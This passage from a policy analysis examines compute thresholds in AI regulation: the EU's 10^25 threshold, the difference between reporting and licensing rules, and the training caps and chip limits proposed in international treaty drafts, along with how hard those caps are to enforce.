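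Treating the threshold as a filter answers Hooker's second claim well, because a filter doesn't have to measure risk. It is a weaker answer to Epoch AI, because a filter still has to pick out the right models. Transformer accepts that reasoning models may fall below the threshold and suggests also covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above it, though it concedes that this is "a bit of a fudge". Cohere's percentile ranking could identify such models, because it relies on ordinary benchmarks, which cost much less than tests for dangerous capabilities.

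### What the number is for

Much of this disagreement comes from different views of what the threshold is for. The table shows what the EU's 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023, would become after three years if it were adjusted to serve each purpose, using the growth rates from earlier sections.

| Purpose | What the number should follow | Number in late 2026 | Effect of a pure systems gain |
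|---|---|---|---|
| Track the frontier | The largest training runs, which grow four- to fivefold a year | 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Up, if the leading developers use it to train larger models |
| Track a fixed capability | The operations needed to reach it, which fall 2.8-fold a year | 5 × 10^23 | None |
| Spare small developers | The operations a fixed budget buys, which grow 1.6-fold a year | 4 × 10^25 | Up, in proportion |

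The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and no compromise would serve all three purposes. A threshold of 4 × 10^25 would be too low to single out frontier models and about 90 times too high to catch every model as capable as a 2023 model at the threshold.

A regulator that moves the threshold in line with the largest training runs needs no separate adjustment for systems gains. The compute used in those runs already reflects how efficiently their developers use their chips, so a further adjustment would count the same gain twice. If only smaller developers improve their software, the largest runs don't change and the threshold should stay where it is.

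For a fixed capability, the number shouldn't move at all, unless developers use the spare chip-time for experiments and find better recipes.

Systems gains matter most when a threshold is meant to spare small developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds often exempt some entities from burdensome compliance to encourage innovation. The software improvement in the example cuts the developer's cost of reaching 10^25 operations from about $25 million to $13 million. To keep the cost of reaching the threshold at $25 million, a regulator would have to double the threshold, which would put the developer's larger model out of scope again. But regulators can't set a threshold for each company's software, so they would have to use a typical efficiency figure, which systems gains have raised by perhaps 1.6-fold since 2023. A company that makes a sudden improvement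 would still come into scope. A revenue test like New York's avoids this problem.

Transformer leaves the long-run choice between raising and lowering open, because its argument concerns only the first appearance of a dangerous capability.

### Reporting triggers and licensing tiers

The consequences of setting the threshold at the wrong level depend on what the law requires of developers who reach it. A reporting rule requires a developer to inform the regulator but lets it continue its work, while a licensing rule bars it from training or releasing the model until the regulator approves.

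A rule should cover a model if

p × M > B

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, M the harm from failing to cover it, and B the burden of covering it. For a reporting rule, M and B are both fairly small. A missed report costs the regulator information, which it may still get from benchmarks or after release. An unnecessary report costs the developer some staff time. For a licence, both are large. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model can be trained or released without review, and if it is too low, many harmless projects have to wait.

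If approval took 60 days and the developer's 5,000 chips sat idle, the rent would come to about $13 million, two-thirds of the price of the training run. The same delay would also prevent more training after the software improves. At 40% utilization, the cluster could perform 10^25 operations in those 60 days.

Under the EU's system, developers must report models trained with more than 10^25 operations but don't need permission to train them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also designate a model that the threshold misses. A licensing system without that power would need to set the threshold correctly.

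Small differences in counting also matter more under a licensing rule than under a reporting rule. If the developer recomputed every intermediate result once, a rule that counts every operation would put its original run just above 10^25 operations. A reporting rule would then require the developer to send a notification, while a licensing rule would make the run illegal without approval. A licensing rule therefore needs a precise definition of which operations count.

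A systems gain never forces a developer over a licensing threshold measured in operations, because the developer can still train the model it originally planned and finish early.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a national approval regime under which only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. The regime could also limit access to the newest chips to developers who take part. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is meant to rise over time so that it affects only a few systems.

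A threshold that rises with the frontier suits reporting requirements better than licensing. If a licensing threshold rises from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations because the frontier has moved, anyone may train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations without approval, whether or not such models have proved safe. Test results are a better reason to raise a licensing threshold. Transformer would raise its threshold after a new generation of models had shown no dangerous capabilities, and Erben and colleagues would count evaluations that consistently find low risk as a reason to raise theirs.

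### Compute caps in treaty drafts

Some proposals for international agreements go further and ban training above a set number of operations, often far fewer than the thresholds in legislation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested limits including 10^21, 10^23 and 10^24 operations, with the highest, 10^25, coming from the campaign group PauseAI.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight more detailed proposals, four of which specify limits. The table shows those four and an earlier treaty draft from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The last column converts limits on processing speed into the equivalent number of H100s, based on their peak 16-bit speed.

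| Proposal | Regulated above | Banned above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 | None |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24 | More than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025 | None | 10^25 | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
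| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

Andrea Miotti is the lead author of both the 2023 draft and *A Narrow Path*, which sets its ban a thousand times higher than the draft did. In four of the proposals, the ban is at least 100 times higher than the level at which regulation begins. A developer would have to double its training operations about seven times to cross a 100-fold gap, so a single software improvement is unlikely to take it from unregulated to illegal training.

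Under the 10^24 cap, the original and larger models of the developer with 5,000 chips are both illegal. Under the 10^25 cap, the original 90-day run is legal, but after the software improvement the developer would have to stop the longer run on day 58. Under *A Narrow Path*, the developer would need a licence for its cluster in either case, and a model of 1.5 × 10^25 operations would need one too.

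The proposed limits would probably fall. Miotti's draft would have countries meet at least once a year to review the cap, on the assumption that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. An international agency could lift the cap only with compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would adjust its cap when a model matched a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models. It recommends that regulators be able to act quickly and cites as an example the Commission's power to amend the EU threshold, which the Commission has not yet used.

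The agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let countries change its training limits after it takes effect. Its limit of 10^24 operations is cautious because nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would need. Several well-known models are only slightly above that limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow the decline in the operations needed for a given capability.

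Miotti's draft defines a floating-point operation as a 32-bit one. Read literally, that definition excludes most of the arithmetic in a run that uses 16-bit or 8-bit matrix multiplication, as large runs now generally do, so the developer's FP16 model would count for almost nothing against the cap. If the definition instead meant converting by bit length, a cap of 10^24 operations would allow 4 × 10^24 in FP8, and the cap would loosen each time developers adopted a shorter format.

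Systems gains also make a cap harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites and other methods can detect most unconcealed data centres with 10,000 H100s or more, but that detection gets much harder below that size. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% cuts the time a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s needs to reach 10^24 operations from about 58 days to 29. Lowering the cap would only shorten the time needed to break it, and raising it would let monitored developers train stronger models. The better response to a systems gain is to keep the cap unchanged and reduce the number of chips that anyone may run unmonitored.

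The 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement leaves a wide margin below its ban on training above 10^24 operations, because 16 H100s at 40% utilization would need about five years to perform that many. Doubling their throughput would cut that to two and a half years, and lowering the limit to 8 chips would bring it back to five. At the same utilization, 16 H100s reach 10^22 operations, the level at which training needs approval, in 18 days, or nine if throughput doubles. The limit therefore protects much better against secret training above the ban than against small runs that should have had approval.
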